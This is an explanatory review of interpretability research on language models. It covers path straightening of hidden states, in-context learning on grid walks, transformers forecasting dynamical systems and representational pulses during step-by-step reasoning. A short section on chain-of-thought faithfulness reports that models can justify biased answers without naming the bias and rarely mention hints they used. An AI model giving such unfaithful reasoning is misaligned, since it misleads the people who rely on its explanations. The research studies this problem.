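The maps of words and weekdays came from averaging many hidden states, which discards the order of the text. At each layer, the hidden states of successive tokens also trace a path. According to the straightening hypothesis, language models learn to straighten this path because they can then predict the next hidden state by extending the line, and turn that prediction into a word. If so, a longer context might improve predictions by straightening the path further.

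### Measuring how much a path turns

The step from one token to the next at layer $p$ is the difference between their hidden states, $\mathbf{v}_k^p = \mathbf{h}_{k+1}^p - \mathbf{h}_k^p$. The angle between two successive steps is

$$c_k^p = \arccos\left(\frac{\mathbf{v}_{k+1}^p\cdot\mathbf{v}_k^p}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_{k+1}^p\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}_k^p\rVert}\right).$$

A text of $n$ tokens has $n-2$ such angles. Their average is its curvature $C^p$, and its straightening is the fall in curvature since the first layer:

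$$C^p = \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k=1}^{n-2} c_k^p, \qquad S^p = C^0 - C^p.$$

For example, a path through the points (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0) takes the step (1,0) twice, so its curvature is 0 degrees. If the last point is (1,1) instead, the steps are (1,0) and (0,1), and the curvature is 90 degrees. Extending the line through the first two points by one step gives (2,0) in both cases, which is correct for the straight path but off by 1.41 step lengths for the bent one.

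### From videos to sentences

The hypothesis comes from research on vision. When something moves across a scene, the brightness of many pixels changes in complicated ways, so the frames follow a curved path in pixel space. In *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*, Hénaff, Bai and colleagues (2021) recorded V1 neurons in anaesthetised macaques shown frames from short videos. In one recording, the curvature was 83 degrees in pixel space and 19 degrees in the neural activity.

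Most of the effects were much smaller. The median curvature for natural videos was 9.9 degrees lower than in simulated neurons that preserved the path in pixel space, and only 23 of 127 recordings were significantly straighter individually. Artificial videos in which the first frame fades into the last are straight in pixel space but don't occur in nature. For these, the neural path was 24.4 degrees *more* curved than in the simulation, so V1 does not straighten everything. The group had earlier found the same contrast between natural and artificial videos in human perception.

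Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, applied the idea to language models. The vision researchers had found no straightening in the image classifier AlexNet and suspected that it appears only in systems trained to predict, as language models are.

Hosseini and Fedorenko measured the curvature of 8,408 sentences' representations in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Curvature fell by roughly 10 degrees from the first layer to the middle ones, then partly rose again. An untrained copy of the model showed no systematic change. Curvature fell further in larger models, in a comparison of five with 82 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It also fell further with more training data, up to 100 million words.

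GPT-2 XL was then given the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and generated the next seven. Its continuations followed straighter paths than the human ones. This fits the hypothesis, but the model always chose its most probable next token, which tends to produce common words and repetition. For example, it continued "He is a" with "very good player, he is a". Predictable text may follow a straighter path even if the model doesn't use straightness to generate it.

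The human brain may also straighten its representations of language. In *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report from brain scans that responses to speech are most curved in lower-level auditory areas and become straighter up the cortical hierarchy.

### Straighter, but still far from straight

The sentence curvatures that Hosseini and Fedorenko plot for GPT-2 XL lie roughly between 100 and 130 degrees, even at layer 20, where straightening is strong. At such angles, extending the line predicts the next hidden state poorly. If all steps have the same length, the extended line has an error of $2\sin(c/2)$ steps, where $c$ is the angle, compared with exactly one step for predicting that the hidden state will not change.

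| Curvature | Error from extending the line |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0 steps |
| 60° | 1 step |
| 90° | 1.41 steps |
| 110° | 1.64 steps |
| 120° | 1.73 steps |

Extending the line therefore helps only below 60 degrees. (The table and the other idealised calculations of curvature in this section follow from the definition and are not published results.)

A path through unrelated points in a high-dimensional space has a curvature of about 120 degrees. The angle exceeds 90 degrees because each step moves away from the point that the previous step moved toward, so successive steps partly cancel. Paths in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL are only slightly straighter.

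Curvature can fall this much even if the path has no predictable direction. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of an unrelated vector for the current token and a context vector that changes by a random step each time. If the random steps are as long as the token vectors, the curvature is about 109 degrees. The context vector moves randomly, yet it lowers the curvature by about as much as training does in GPT-2 XL. Hosseini and Fedorenko acknowledge this possibility. Predicting language may favour slowly changing information, such as the topic, and straighten paths as a side effect.

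Mixing the previous token's vector into each hidden state, as previous-token heads do, also lowers curvature. If the token vectors are unrelated, adding half of the previous token's vector reduces curvature from 120 to 100 degrees.

Two other studies raise doubts about extrapolation. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) found that, at the layer that makes the prediction, the hidden states have almost no tendency to keep moving in the same direction from word to word. It concludes that language models do not use the path in their own processing, although the path does help predict how much effort a word costs human readers. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026), the path was straightest at the last word of a sentence, and surprise peaked immediately afterwards. If a straight path made the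 next word easy to predict, surprise should have been low at that point.

Part of the hidden state could follow a smooth path even if an average over all dimensions doesn't show it. Lubana and colleagues split each token's representation into a predictable component and a new one. They found that the predictable component moves smoothly from token to token, and that editing it changes the model's predictions.

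### Longer walks on a grid

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether straightening increases as a model learns from its prompt. They used the base version of Gemma 2 27B. For comparison, they first measured straightening in 600 passages of natural text and in shuffled versions of the same passages. Natural text had much more straightening, which peaked in layers 15 to 25 of the model's 46. Shuffling changes only the order of the words, so the effect depends on the text's structure as well as the model's architecture.

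Hosseini and colleagues then adapted the graph task that Park and colleagues introduced. The prompt was a random walk over 36 words on a six-by-six grid, and it included a five-word test walk. No four-word run from the test walk appeared elsewhere in the prompt, although the individual steps could. The test walk came either within the first 64 tokens or at the end of a prompt of up to 1,024 tokens.

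With the short context, the model gave similar output scores, or logits, to neighbours of the current word and to other words. With the long context, it gave the neighbours clearly higher logits. The path through the test walk also became straighter in layers 15 to 25, with an effect size of 0.75 (Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in standard deviations). Its participation ratio fell by 1.37 standard deviations, meaning it filled fewer dimensions, and it stretched more along one main direction, by 0.93 standard deviations.

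To check for copying, Hosseini and colleagues also placed some test walks once near the start of the prompt. This made no difference to straightening ($d = 0.007$) and very little to the neighbours' logits ($d = 0.10$). They conclude that the model does not rely only on copying but also uses a learned representation of the graph. But the grid has 60 links, which a walk can cross in either direction, so each step already occurs about eight times in 1,000 tokens. One more occurrence would hardly help a model that copies single steps.

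Hosseini and colleagues also measured straightening at five context lengths, from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Average straightening correlated with the average neighbour logit at 0.99. However, two quantities that both rise with context can easily correlate this strongly over only five points. For example, the numbers 1 to 5 correlate with their squares at 0.98. Raw logits are also a poor measure of prediction, because adding the same amount to every word's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The gap between the logits of neighbours and other words is a better measure, and it correlated with straightening at 0.87. A stronger test would be to keep the context length fixed and check whether the model predicts better on walks with straighter paths.

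### Does the model extend the line?

It would be surprising if extrapolation helped in the grid task, because the walk has no tendency to keep going in the same direction. From the middle of the grid, extending the line would predict the word straight ahead, which comes next only a quarter of the time.

The new map of the words could explain the straightening instead. If all 36 words are equally far apart, a random walk has an average curvature of 138 degrees, partly because it doubles back on itself 30% of the time. If the words lie on a flat grid, the average is 97 degrees. Arranging the words as a grid would therefore straighten the path by about 40 degrees without making the walk's direction any more predictable. It would also lower the participation ratio, since the grid is flat. Hosseini and colleagues plotted an early, a middle and a late layer of the instruction-tuned version of the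 model, and the map was clearest in the late one. Straightening in the base model had already declined by that layer, which fits this explanation less well.

The model's predictions could show directly whether it extrapolates. If it extends the line, it should give the word straight ahead a higher probability than the words to the left and right. If it uses only the map or copies earlier steps, it should give all three words about the same probability.

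### A hidden grid

In a harder version of the task, each of the 16 places on a four-by-four grid had four related words, such as four animals or four foods. At each step of the walk, the prompt showed one of the current place's four words at random. After up to 2,048 tokens, the model was more likely to predict words from neighbouring places, and the path of its representations had become straighter ($d = 1.16$).

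Hosseini and colleagues then removed certain word pairs from the prompt. "Dog" might never come before "bread", for instance, although other animals came before other foods. After a long context, the model still favoured the second word of a removed pair far more than after a short one ($d = 2.2$), though less than words that had appeared in that position ($d = 0.78$). The path also straightened for the removed pairs ($d = 0.6$).

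Copying exact word pairs cannot explain this result. But every link between places still appeared in the prompt through other word pairs, and the words at each place already had similar meanings. If "cat" comes before "rice", a model that looks for similar words could guess that "dog" may come before "bread". The experiment is good evidence that the model generalises across related words, but it does not show that the model can infer a link between two places that the walk never connected.

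### Questions and answers

In question-and-answer prompts, straightening did not track in-context learning. Hosseini and colleagues gave the model eight examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and then a test question. They divided each example into the question ("Q: Latvia"), the template that leads to the answer (a line break and "A:"), and the answer ("Riga"). They analysed only prompts in which the model answered the test question correctly.

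| Part of the prompt | Change in straightening over the examples |
|---|---|
| Question | Falls sharply after the first example ($d = 2.18$), then stays about the same |
| Template | Rises steadily |
| Answer | No significant change ($p = 0.72$) |

The template showed a similar pattern in other tasks, but the answers showed no consistent trend. In multiple-choice riddles, eight earlier examples straightened the path through the list of options ($d = 1.8$) but made the path through the answer more curved ($d = 1.0$).

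Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different strategies for in-context learning depending on the prompt, and suggest that only some of these strategies straighten the path. On this view, the model uses one strategy to continue a story or a walk and another, perhaps involving task vectors, to map a question to its answer.

The results rule out straightening as a general sign of in-context learning. They are weaker evidence for separate mechanisms, because one mechanism can affect the path differently in different texts. An induction head, for example, can copy both the next word of a walk and the next piece of a template. Curvature is also hard to measure at the answers, because an angle needs three hidden states. If an answer is a single token, its curvature also depends on the tokens around it. The first question has almost no text before it, which could explain some of its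 difference from later questions.

Their study was correlational and covered one family of models. Hosseini and colleagues name both as limits.

### Curvature and the model's uncertainty

King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, looked at individual tokens and intervened on the path. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities,

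$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token, 1 bit if two tokens are equally likely, and 3 bits if eight are. For each token, they compared the entropy with the average of three recent angles in the path.

In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, more curved paths came with higher entropy. The relationship was strongest in the middle layers, where the paths were straightest. But the correlation peaked at only about 0.15, so curvature accounts for at most about 2% of the variation in entropy. In versions of Pythia saved during training, the relationship became much stronger after about 2 billion tokens, or 0.7% of training, at the same time as curvature dropped.

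To test for a causal effect, King and colleagues pushed a token's hidden state at a middle layer by a fifth of the length of a step. They did this 300 times per token and checked whether the pushes that increased curvature also increased entropy. The directions they drew the pushes from made a large difference:

| Possible directions of the push | Reliable link between curvature and entropy? |
|---|---|
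| Any direction | No |
| A random plane | No |
| The plane in which hidden states vary most | No |
| The plane in which this text's steps vary most | Yes |
| The plane of the last two steps | Yes, the strongest |

King and colleagues interpret this as evidence that entropy depends on curvature along the model's own path, but the comparison with random pushes is not very informative. GPT-2 XL's hidden states have 1,600 dimensions, and a random push is almost at right angles to the plane of the last two steps, so it typically changes the latest angle by less than 1 degree. A push within the plane can change it by up to about 12 degrees. Nearly all of a random push therefore affects entropy in ways unrelated to curvature, which would obscure any effect of curvature. King and colleagues reweighted the results to compare pushes with similar changes in curvature, but that does not remove these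 other effects.

The plane in which hidden states vary most is a better control, since pushes within it are also limited to two dimensions. Pushes in the plane of the last two steps had a different effect from pushes in this control plane, which suggests that the direction of recent steps matters. It is harder to show that the angle itself matters, because a push in the plane of the last two steps also changes how close the hidden state is to the previous token's hidden state. In Pythia's late layers, the relationship reversed, but the pushes there also disrupted the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

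### Training for straightness

King and colleagues also trained small 12-layer models on 100 million tokens. They penalized curvature at layers 7 and 8 in some models, rewarded it in others, and trained the rest normally. The penalty straightened paths in the middle layers. The penalized models had slightly lower entropy on all three test datasets, while the models with more curved paths had higher entropy on two of the three. The comparison covered only sentences whose curvature changed in the intended direction under both the penalty and the reward.

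Straighter paths made the models more confident but no better at predicting. The validation loss, which measures how much probability a model gives to the token that comes next, was similar in all three groups. If straightness made prediction easier, the penalty should have lowered the loss. Applying the penalty at other layers raised the loss. Straightness may still be useful in some settings, since the models and datasets were small. King and colleagues also cite work by Huang, LeCun and Balestriero in which a related penalty helped a model learn from less data.

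A network can easily produce a straight path in useless ways. For example, it could keep only each token's position and place the tokens at equal intervals along a line. Niu, Savin and Simoncelli (2023), in *Learning predictive neural representations by straightening natural videos*, therefore added a second term to their training objective to prevent such solutions. King and colleagues' models also had to predict tokens, which serves the same purpose.

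### Forecasting an unseen system

Transformers can also continue a series of numbers from a physical system that they never saw in training. This is a cleaner test of how a model predicts, because researchers can calculate the correct dynamics. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (Bao, Lai and Gilpin, 2026) tested transformers with only two layers and one attention head per layer. Each transformer learned to forecast one variable of one system, with the variable's values converted into 100 possible tokens. It then had to continue a series of up to 512 values from a different system. Across 100 pairs of systems, the transformers beat simple baselines such as predicting the average.

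A single variable usually doesn't determine what happens next. For example, a pendulum at its lowest point could be swinging left or right, but you can tell which from its last two positions. Using several past values as coordinates is called delay embedding. By Takens' theorem, if the system's long-run motion fills a surface of $d$ dimensions, $2d+1$ past values are enough to recover the surface's main geometric features.

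Bao and colleagues found signs that the transformers do this. They tested the models on versions of Lorenz-96, a system whose number of variables researchers can choose. For each version, they measured how many past values a simple statistical model needs to best imitate the transformer's predictions. That number rose linearly with the dimension of the system's motion, as did a measure of how many dimensions the attention patterns filled. The transformers saw only one variable, so they must have inferred the system's complexity from the context.

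The next step is to predict how the reconstructed state changes. One method estimates its current rate of change and moves it accordingly, and extending a line is the simplest version of this. Another uses a transfer operator, which describes how a whole probability distribution over states changes. If researchers divide the possible states into cells, the operator becomes a table $P$, where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from cell $i$ to cell $j$:

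$$p_{t+1}(j) = \sum_i p_t(i)\,P_{ij}.$$

Suppose a system has two regions and stays in its current region with probability 0.9 at each step. If it starts in region A, the probabilities for A and B are 0.9 and 0.1 after one step, 0.82 and 0.18 after two, and they eventually approach 0.5 each. This 50/50 distribution is called invariant because further steps don't change it. The difference between the two probabilities is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, and 0.8 is the operator's second-largest eigenvalue (the largest is always 1). When the second-largest eigenvalue is close to 1, the system stays in certain regions for a long time.

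Bao and colleagues reconstructed such a table from each transformer's predictions and compared it with one calculated from all the variables of the real system. The largest eigenvalues matched closely, and the invariant distributions and the regions where the system lingers were similar. The models had apparently captured the system's overall pattern of motion as well as its next few values.

A model can estimate the table by counting. If the context contains $N_i$ visits to cell $i$ and $c_{ij}$ of them lead to cell $j$, the estimate is $c_{ij}/N_i$. When $M_i$ cells can follow cell $i$, the expected error, measured as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, is approximately

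$$\frac{M_i - 1}{2N_i}.$$

With five possible next cells, the predicted error is 0.1 after 20 visits and 0.05 after 40, so doubling the context should halve the error. The transformers' errors fell at about this rate as the context grew.

This is good evidence about what the models predict, but weaker evidence about how they compute it. Bao and colleagues derived the tables from the models' outputs, and any sufficiently accurate predictor would give similar tables. Their evidence for counting is the way the error falls, together with earlier work showing that two-layer transformers can count which tokens follow which. Such counting is a statistical form of the copying that induction heads do.

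Counting would also be enough to predict the walks on a grid. The transfer operator of a random walk is a table of each word's neighbours and their probabilities, and the model could fill in more of it from a longer walk. Its predictions would then improve with context even if the path stayed as curved as before.

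## How do representations change while a model reasons step by step?

Chun and colleagues tracked what information the hidden states gain or lose, which curvature does not show, in chains of thought that solve a problem in many small steps. They found that the hidden states separate the possible answers to a step most clearly just before the model writes the answer. The separation then fades and partly returns when a later step needs that answer.

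### Problems with known intermediate answers

The main task is to evaluate nested expressions such as ((True and False) or (True xor True)), where "xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each operation is a tree node that combines the values of its two children and passes the result to its parent. The 256 expressions each have 31 nodes on five levels, and half of the expressions are true.

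Even scoring 59%, as Ministral 3 8B Reasoning does without a chain of thought, requires very little calculation. If the three operators are equally common and the constants are random, a model can be right two-thirds of the time by looking only at the outermost operator and answering "True" for "or" and "False" for "and".

The other task is in prose. The model reads a short description of an applicant, such as a 41-year-old financial analyst with an income of $63,000, and checks four criteria: age, income, credit score and savings. It then combines the criteria in two pairs, each with "and" or "or", and combines the two results into a final decision, for a total of seven yes-or-no answers. With a strict format, Ministral got all seven right for all 256 applicants.

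For the expressions, the format prescribed the order of the nodes and three parts for every step: a header with the node's number, a "Logic:" line with the operation, and a "Result:" line with the answer. Chun and colleagues recorded hidden states at the last token of the header, of "Logic:" and of "Result:". All three tokens come before the node's answer, so the hidden states can't separate true nodes from false ones simply because that answer is already in the text.

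At each marker, they grouped the 256 hidden states by the correct answer to one node and calculated the manifold capacity. They could do this for any node at any marker, such as node 5 while the model was working on node 11.

### How one answer comes and goes

In a smaller tree with four levels, node 11 combines the answers to nodes 5 and 6. The capacity for node 5's answer changed as follows at layer 20 of the model's 32 layers:

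| Stage of the chain of thought | Capacity for node 5's answer |
|---|---|
| The model starts on node 5 | Rises |
| Just before it writes node 5's answer | Highest |
| It works on the nodes in between | Falls to about the baseline |
| It works on node 11, the parent | Rises again, but less |

Other nodes followed the same pattern, which Chun and colleagues describe as a pulse. At a node's header and Logic markers, capacity starts to rise in layers 13 to 15. At the Result marker, capacity is high throughout the network and peaks in the deep layers. After the model writes the answer and continues the chain, the early layers still separate the answer fairly well, but capacity drops in layers 13 to 15 and stays low in later layers. The dimension stays at about 10 throughout the chain.

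The accuracy of linear probes on held-out problems also peaks when the model solves a node, but it stays above 90% while the model works on the next two nodes. By then, capacity has fallen almost to its level for random labels.

Chun and colleagues conclude that high probe accuracy means the hidden state has retained the answer, while high capacity means the answer is in a form that the next computation can easily read. They suggest that the model clears each answer from its active workspace after using it, so that old values do not interfere with new ones. They call this process dynamic manifold management.

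### Is a retained answer really out of reach?

When a linear probe can read an answer with over 90% accuracy, the answer is still available to a linear readout. It is also mostly already in a form that the next layer can use, because each attention and feed-forward block starts with a linear projection.

Capacity can fall sharply while most answers remain readable, because it depends on a boundary that puts *every* hidden state on the correct side. Suppose the true and false hidden states for a node point in exactly opposite directions. The capacity is then 4. If 6 of the 256 instead point in unrelated directions, at right angles to all the others, it falls to 0.57. A probe could still classify at least 250 of the 256 correctly, or 98%. (This calculation uses the capacity formula and is not a published result.)

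This objection doesn't rule out a weaker version of the distinction. Long calculations need very reliable intermediate answers. If each of 31 steps were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would be right in only 4% of problems. High capacity could therefore mark the moments when an answer is reliable enough to compute with, while high probe accuracy marks the longer period when most of the information about the answer is still present.

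Hidden states do not carry over from one token to the next, so any information a token contains about an earlier step must arrive through attention. Low capacity at a later token may therefore mean that the model did not retrieve the old answer, rather than that it cleared the answer away.

Later layers may actively weaken the representation of the previous answer, since early layers separate that answer better than later ones do. Each block only adds to the hidden state, so the later blocks must either cancel the old answer or add other information that outweighs it. The high probe accuracy suggests that cancellation is the less likely of the two.

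### Computing an answer or preparing to write it?

The highest peak comes at the Result marker, just one opening quotation mark before the answer. Chun and colleagues found that, at this marker, the hidden-state directions that best separate true from false are nearly the same for all the nodes. They presume that this shared direction encodes "True" or "False". The peak could therefore come from the model preparing to write the word, which it would need to do even if it had worked out the answer much earlier.

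The rise in a child's capacity during its parent's step is more informative, but in the standard format it has a similar explanation. The model restates the children's values on the parent's Logic line, for example as "True and True", so it might separate them only in order to write them. To test this, Chun and colleagues stopped the model from writing some of this text:

| What the model left out | Child's capacity during the parent's step |
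|---|---|
| The children's values | No significant difference from the standard format |
| The whole expression on the Logic line, replaced by asterisks | Still rises |
| The logic of the groups in the applicant task | Still rises |

These experiments rule out preparation to write the children's values as the only cause. In the applicant task, the model still answered everything correctly.

Chun and colleagues found that the directions for the left and right children's values point slightly away from each other, so the hidden states probably represent the children's values separately. Hidden states that separated only the parent's answer would also partly separate each child's value, because a child agrees with its parent two-thirds of the time when inputs are random and operators are equally common. But the left and right directions would then be similar, since both children tend to agree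 with the parent.

The left child's direction was nearly the same throughout the tree, and so was the right child's. Chun and colleagues take this as a sign that the model applies one local rule to every subproblem, but the shared directions only show that the inputs have a consistent format. Evaluating "and", "or" or "xor" doesn't require telling left from right, because the result depends only on how many inputs are true. The separate directions could reflect only the order in which the inputs appear in the text. Testing an operator for which order matters, such as "implies", would show whether the model uses the distinction.

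At the Logic marker, the directions for a node's own answer were similar only for the lowest nodes, whose inputs are constants. For most other nodes, the directions were nearly perpendicular. Preparation for output might also explain this pattern. On the Logic line of a lowest node, the expression starts with "True" or "False", which matches the node's answer two-thirds of the time. For higher nodes, it starts with a node number. The large angles are also weak evidence that the model uses different directions. A boundary fitted to 256 points in 4,096 dimensions depends partly on accidental differences between the examples, so two estimates of the same direction can look quite different.

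Researchers could separate computation from output more directly by swapping the answer words. If they prompted the model to write "False" for every true node and "True" for every false one, they could check whether the direction at the Result marker corresponds to the node's value or to the word the model writes.

### Fetching earlier answers

Attention could explain how a child's answer returns. For each parent and child, Chun and colleagues took the largest attention weight from the parent's Logic string to the child's Result string across all heads in a given layer, such as layer 20. Attention was noticeably strong between parents and their children, and the weight correlated at 0.72 with the capacity for the child's answer during the parent's step. Attention followed a similar pattern when asterisks replaced the expressions.

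The correlation doesn't show whether attention restores the separation or the model attends more to answers that are already separable, and Chun and colleagues describe it both ways. The first explanation makes more sense because they measured the capacity at the parent's step, after the model could have fetched the answer. But the rise begins in layers 13 to 15, so attention at layer 20 comes too late to start it.

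Chun and colleagues varied the prompts but did not change the hidden states or the attention weights. Blocking attention from node 11 to node 5's result would show whether the capacity for node 5 still rises and whether the model still gets node 11 right. Replacing node 5's value in the hidden states at node 11 would test whether the model uses the separation.

### Is space in the hidden state scarce?

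According to Chun and colleagues, the pulses reduce the number of directions a model needs. A model that kept every intermediate answer separable would need a direction for each one and would quickly run out of directions. If it keeps only the two children and the current node separable, it needs as few as three.

Ministral's hidden states do not appear to be short of dimensions. They have 4,096, so giving each of 31 answers its own direction would use less than 1% of them. The dimension of about 10 is the number of directions along which the hidden states mainly vary, and it doesn't measure how many they could use. Such a low number is consistent with a model that saves space, but also with one that doesn't keep old answers because it can look them up.

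The true limit could still be well below 4,096. Hidden states also have to represent grammar, format and position, and an old answer might interfere with a calculation even if there is room to store it. If a shortage of room causes the pulses, they should get sharper as the trees grow and be weaker in models with wider hidden states. Chun and colleagues leave open whether larger models with wider hidden states show the same pulses.

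### Other models and wrong answers

Chun and colleagues found similar pulses in three other models, and in Ministral when it could describe the applicant in free-form sentences. These runs were less accurate.

| Task | Model | All steps correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| Expressions | Qwen 2.5 14B | 94.5% | 96.9% |
| Expressions | gpt-oss-20b | 66.4% | 78.1% |
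| Applicants, strict format | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Applicants, free sentences | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 77.0% | 83.2% |
| Applicants, free sentences | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.4% | 64.8% |

The free sentences help test whether the strict format itself produces the pulses, but their results are harder to interpret. Each sentence only had to begin with the item's label, and Ministral wrote sentences such as "Both C1 and C2 are met, so this item is met." By the end of such a sentence, the hidden states could separate the children's answers just because the model had restated them.

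Ministral's chains for the expressions provide almost no evidence about errors, because only 5 of the 256 contained a wrong step. At least three of those five still ended in the right answer, which can happen by luck because a wrong input to "or" makes no difference if the other input is true.

Errors were more common when asterisks hid the expressions, especially near the top of the tree, and nodes with lower accuracy also had lower capacity. This correlation arises partly because Chun and colleagues labelled the hidden states by the correct answers. When the model confidently computes "True" for a false node, its hidden state is labelled false but lies among the states for true nodes. This lowers the capacity even if the model separates its own answers perfectly. Chun and colleagues describe the lower capacity as a natural result of the lower accuracy.

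Labelling the hidden states by the model's own answers, as well as by the correct ones, would distinguish two kinds of error. If capacity were high for the model's answers but low for the correct ones, the model would have clearly represented a wrong value. If capacity were low for both, the model would have failed to separate the alternatives. The runs by gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 2.5 7B contain enough mistakes for this comparison.

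### Does the written reasoning determine the answer?

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models can justify a biased answer without mentioning what biased it. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues edited chains of thought by cutting them short, adding mistakes and paraphrasing the text, as *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts. According to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), answers can stay the same after such edits, which suggests that the answers depend only weakly on the written steps.

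Later findings differ. *Lie to Me* describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although the comparison used only one kind of misleading hint and one benchmark. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that when reasoning models used a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) objected that such tests confuse whether a chain of thought is complete with whether it causally affects the answer. As *Measuring AI Reasoning* explains, a hint that the chain never mentions can still affect the answer through the chain.

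Chun and colleagues see the pulses as evidence that the written reasoning drives the answer rather than justifying it afterwards. The timing supports this. If Ministral had solved the whole problem before it started writing, there would be no obvious reason for it to separate each answer exactly at the step that uses it, and its 59% accuracy without a chain of thought shows that it usually can't solve the problem in advance. But the pulses don't show that the written words themselves matter, because when the model attends to node 5's result, it reads hidden states that may contain its own calculation as well as the written "True".

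The benefit of a chain of thought doesn't always come from its meaning. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that models can solve some complex problems by writing meaningless dots. It concludes that models use the text they write as external memory and also run several computations in parallel, including shortcuts.

Inserting a mistake into a chain of thought tests more directly whether the model relies on the written steps. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took chains that had led Gemma 2 9B to a correct answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They used problems from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

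| Benchmark | Accuracy before the change | Continuations that followed the mistake to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning mostly doesn't affect the answer on easy tasks and determines it more often on hard ones. The same trend appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and, more weakly, in a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. But a model can notice a wrong number and recalculate it from the question, which is still in the prompt, even if it relied on the right number before. The low figure for GSM8K therefore does not show that models ignore their correct steps.

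Difficulty may also matter less than they suggest. Of the variation their statistical model explains, they attribute 98.8% to the task and 0.8% to the type of mistake. Yet on multistep arithmetic, one of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the language model followed 64.5% of changed numbers but at most 24.2% of verbal mistakes, such as a confident statement of a wrong answer.

BIG-Bench Hard also includes true-or-false expressions, on which the model followed between 18.6% and 24.2% of the mistakes, all of them verbal. The model should be much less able to recover from a mistake in an expression with 31 operations, because it can rarely solve one without writing the steps. Changing one intermediate result in Ministral's chains, for example from "True" to "False", would show whether the parent follows the text. Researchers could also measure whether the parent's hidden states separate by the written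 value or by the correct one.

### Representations that match but do not matter

Evidence from inside other models shows why the pulses need to be tested with an intervention. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden state at the answer with and without a chain of thought, across five models and four datasets. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and treated each feature as a concept.

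The hidden states with and without the chain of thought generally had many concepts in common. To test whether the shared concepts affected the answer, Wang and colleagues removed them from the hidden state produced without the chain and measured how far the answer's probability fell. It fell much more than when they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. But the amount of overlap hardly predicted the size of the effect. Above-median overlap raised the chance of an above-median effect only from 50% to about 54%. In a case study, some of the concepts that affected the answer did not appear in the written reasoning.

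The study covers only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a chain of thought. It therefore leaves out problems that a model can solve only by writing out the steps, and those problems matter most for the pulses.

Jia and Mu similarly found that predicting a model's behaviour from its hidden states was easier than controlling it. Their probes could predict from Gemma's hidden states whether it would ignore, correct or follow a mistake. Pushing the hidden states along one probe's direction did not change that behaviour, but pushing along eight directions stopped the model from following the mistake in about a quarter of the cases where it otherwise would have. A pulse could also be easy to measure but contribute little to the answer.

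### Comparison with a global workspace

Chun and colleagues liken the residual stream to a global workspace, an idea from neuroscience. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed the version of the theory that describes the brain. The theory holds that many specialised processes run in parallel and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that many of them can read. Chun and colleagues suggest that a language model's written text stores information outside the workspace until the model needs it.

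In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested the idea in much more detail in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for directions in the hidden states that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they averaged the effect of a small change in the hidden state at position $t$ on the last layer's hidden states at that position and all later ones:

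$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The average covers 1,000 varied prompts, so it reflects a direction's general effect rather than its effect in one text. Multiplying the output layer's vector for a word by $J_\ell$ gives that word's direction at layer $\ell$. The J-space consists of all combinations of a small number of these directions, usually up to 25, with non-negative weights.

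The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify the animal as a spider without writing the word. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the intended answer in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

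They also found a direction for each unspoken concept without using the J-space, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside contained only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but exchanging it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the part outside. When they kept the concept's J-space activity fixed, exchanging the part outside worked in only 6% of cases. Unlike the pulses, these experiments establish that the model uses the representations.

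| | Chun and colleagues | Gurnee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What acts as the workspace | The residual stream as a whole | A part with at most about 10% of its variance |
| Where it operates | Capacity starts to rise 41–47% of the way through the layers | From about 38% to 92% of the way through |
| Type of reasoning | Written steps | Mostly unspoken steps |
| Main evidence | Changes in separability, with masked prompts | Exchanging or removing directions |

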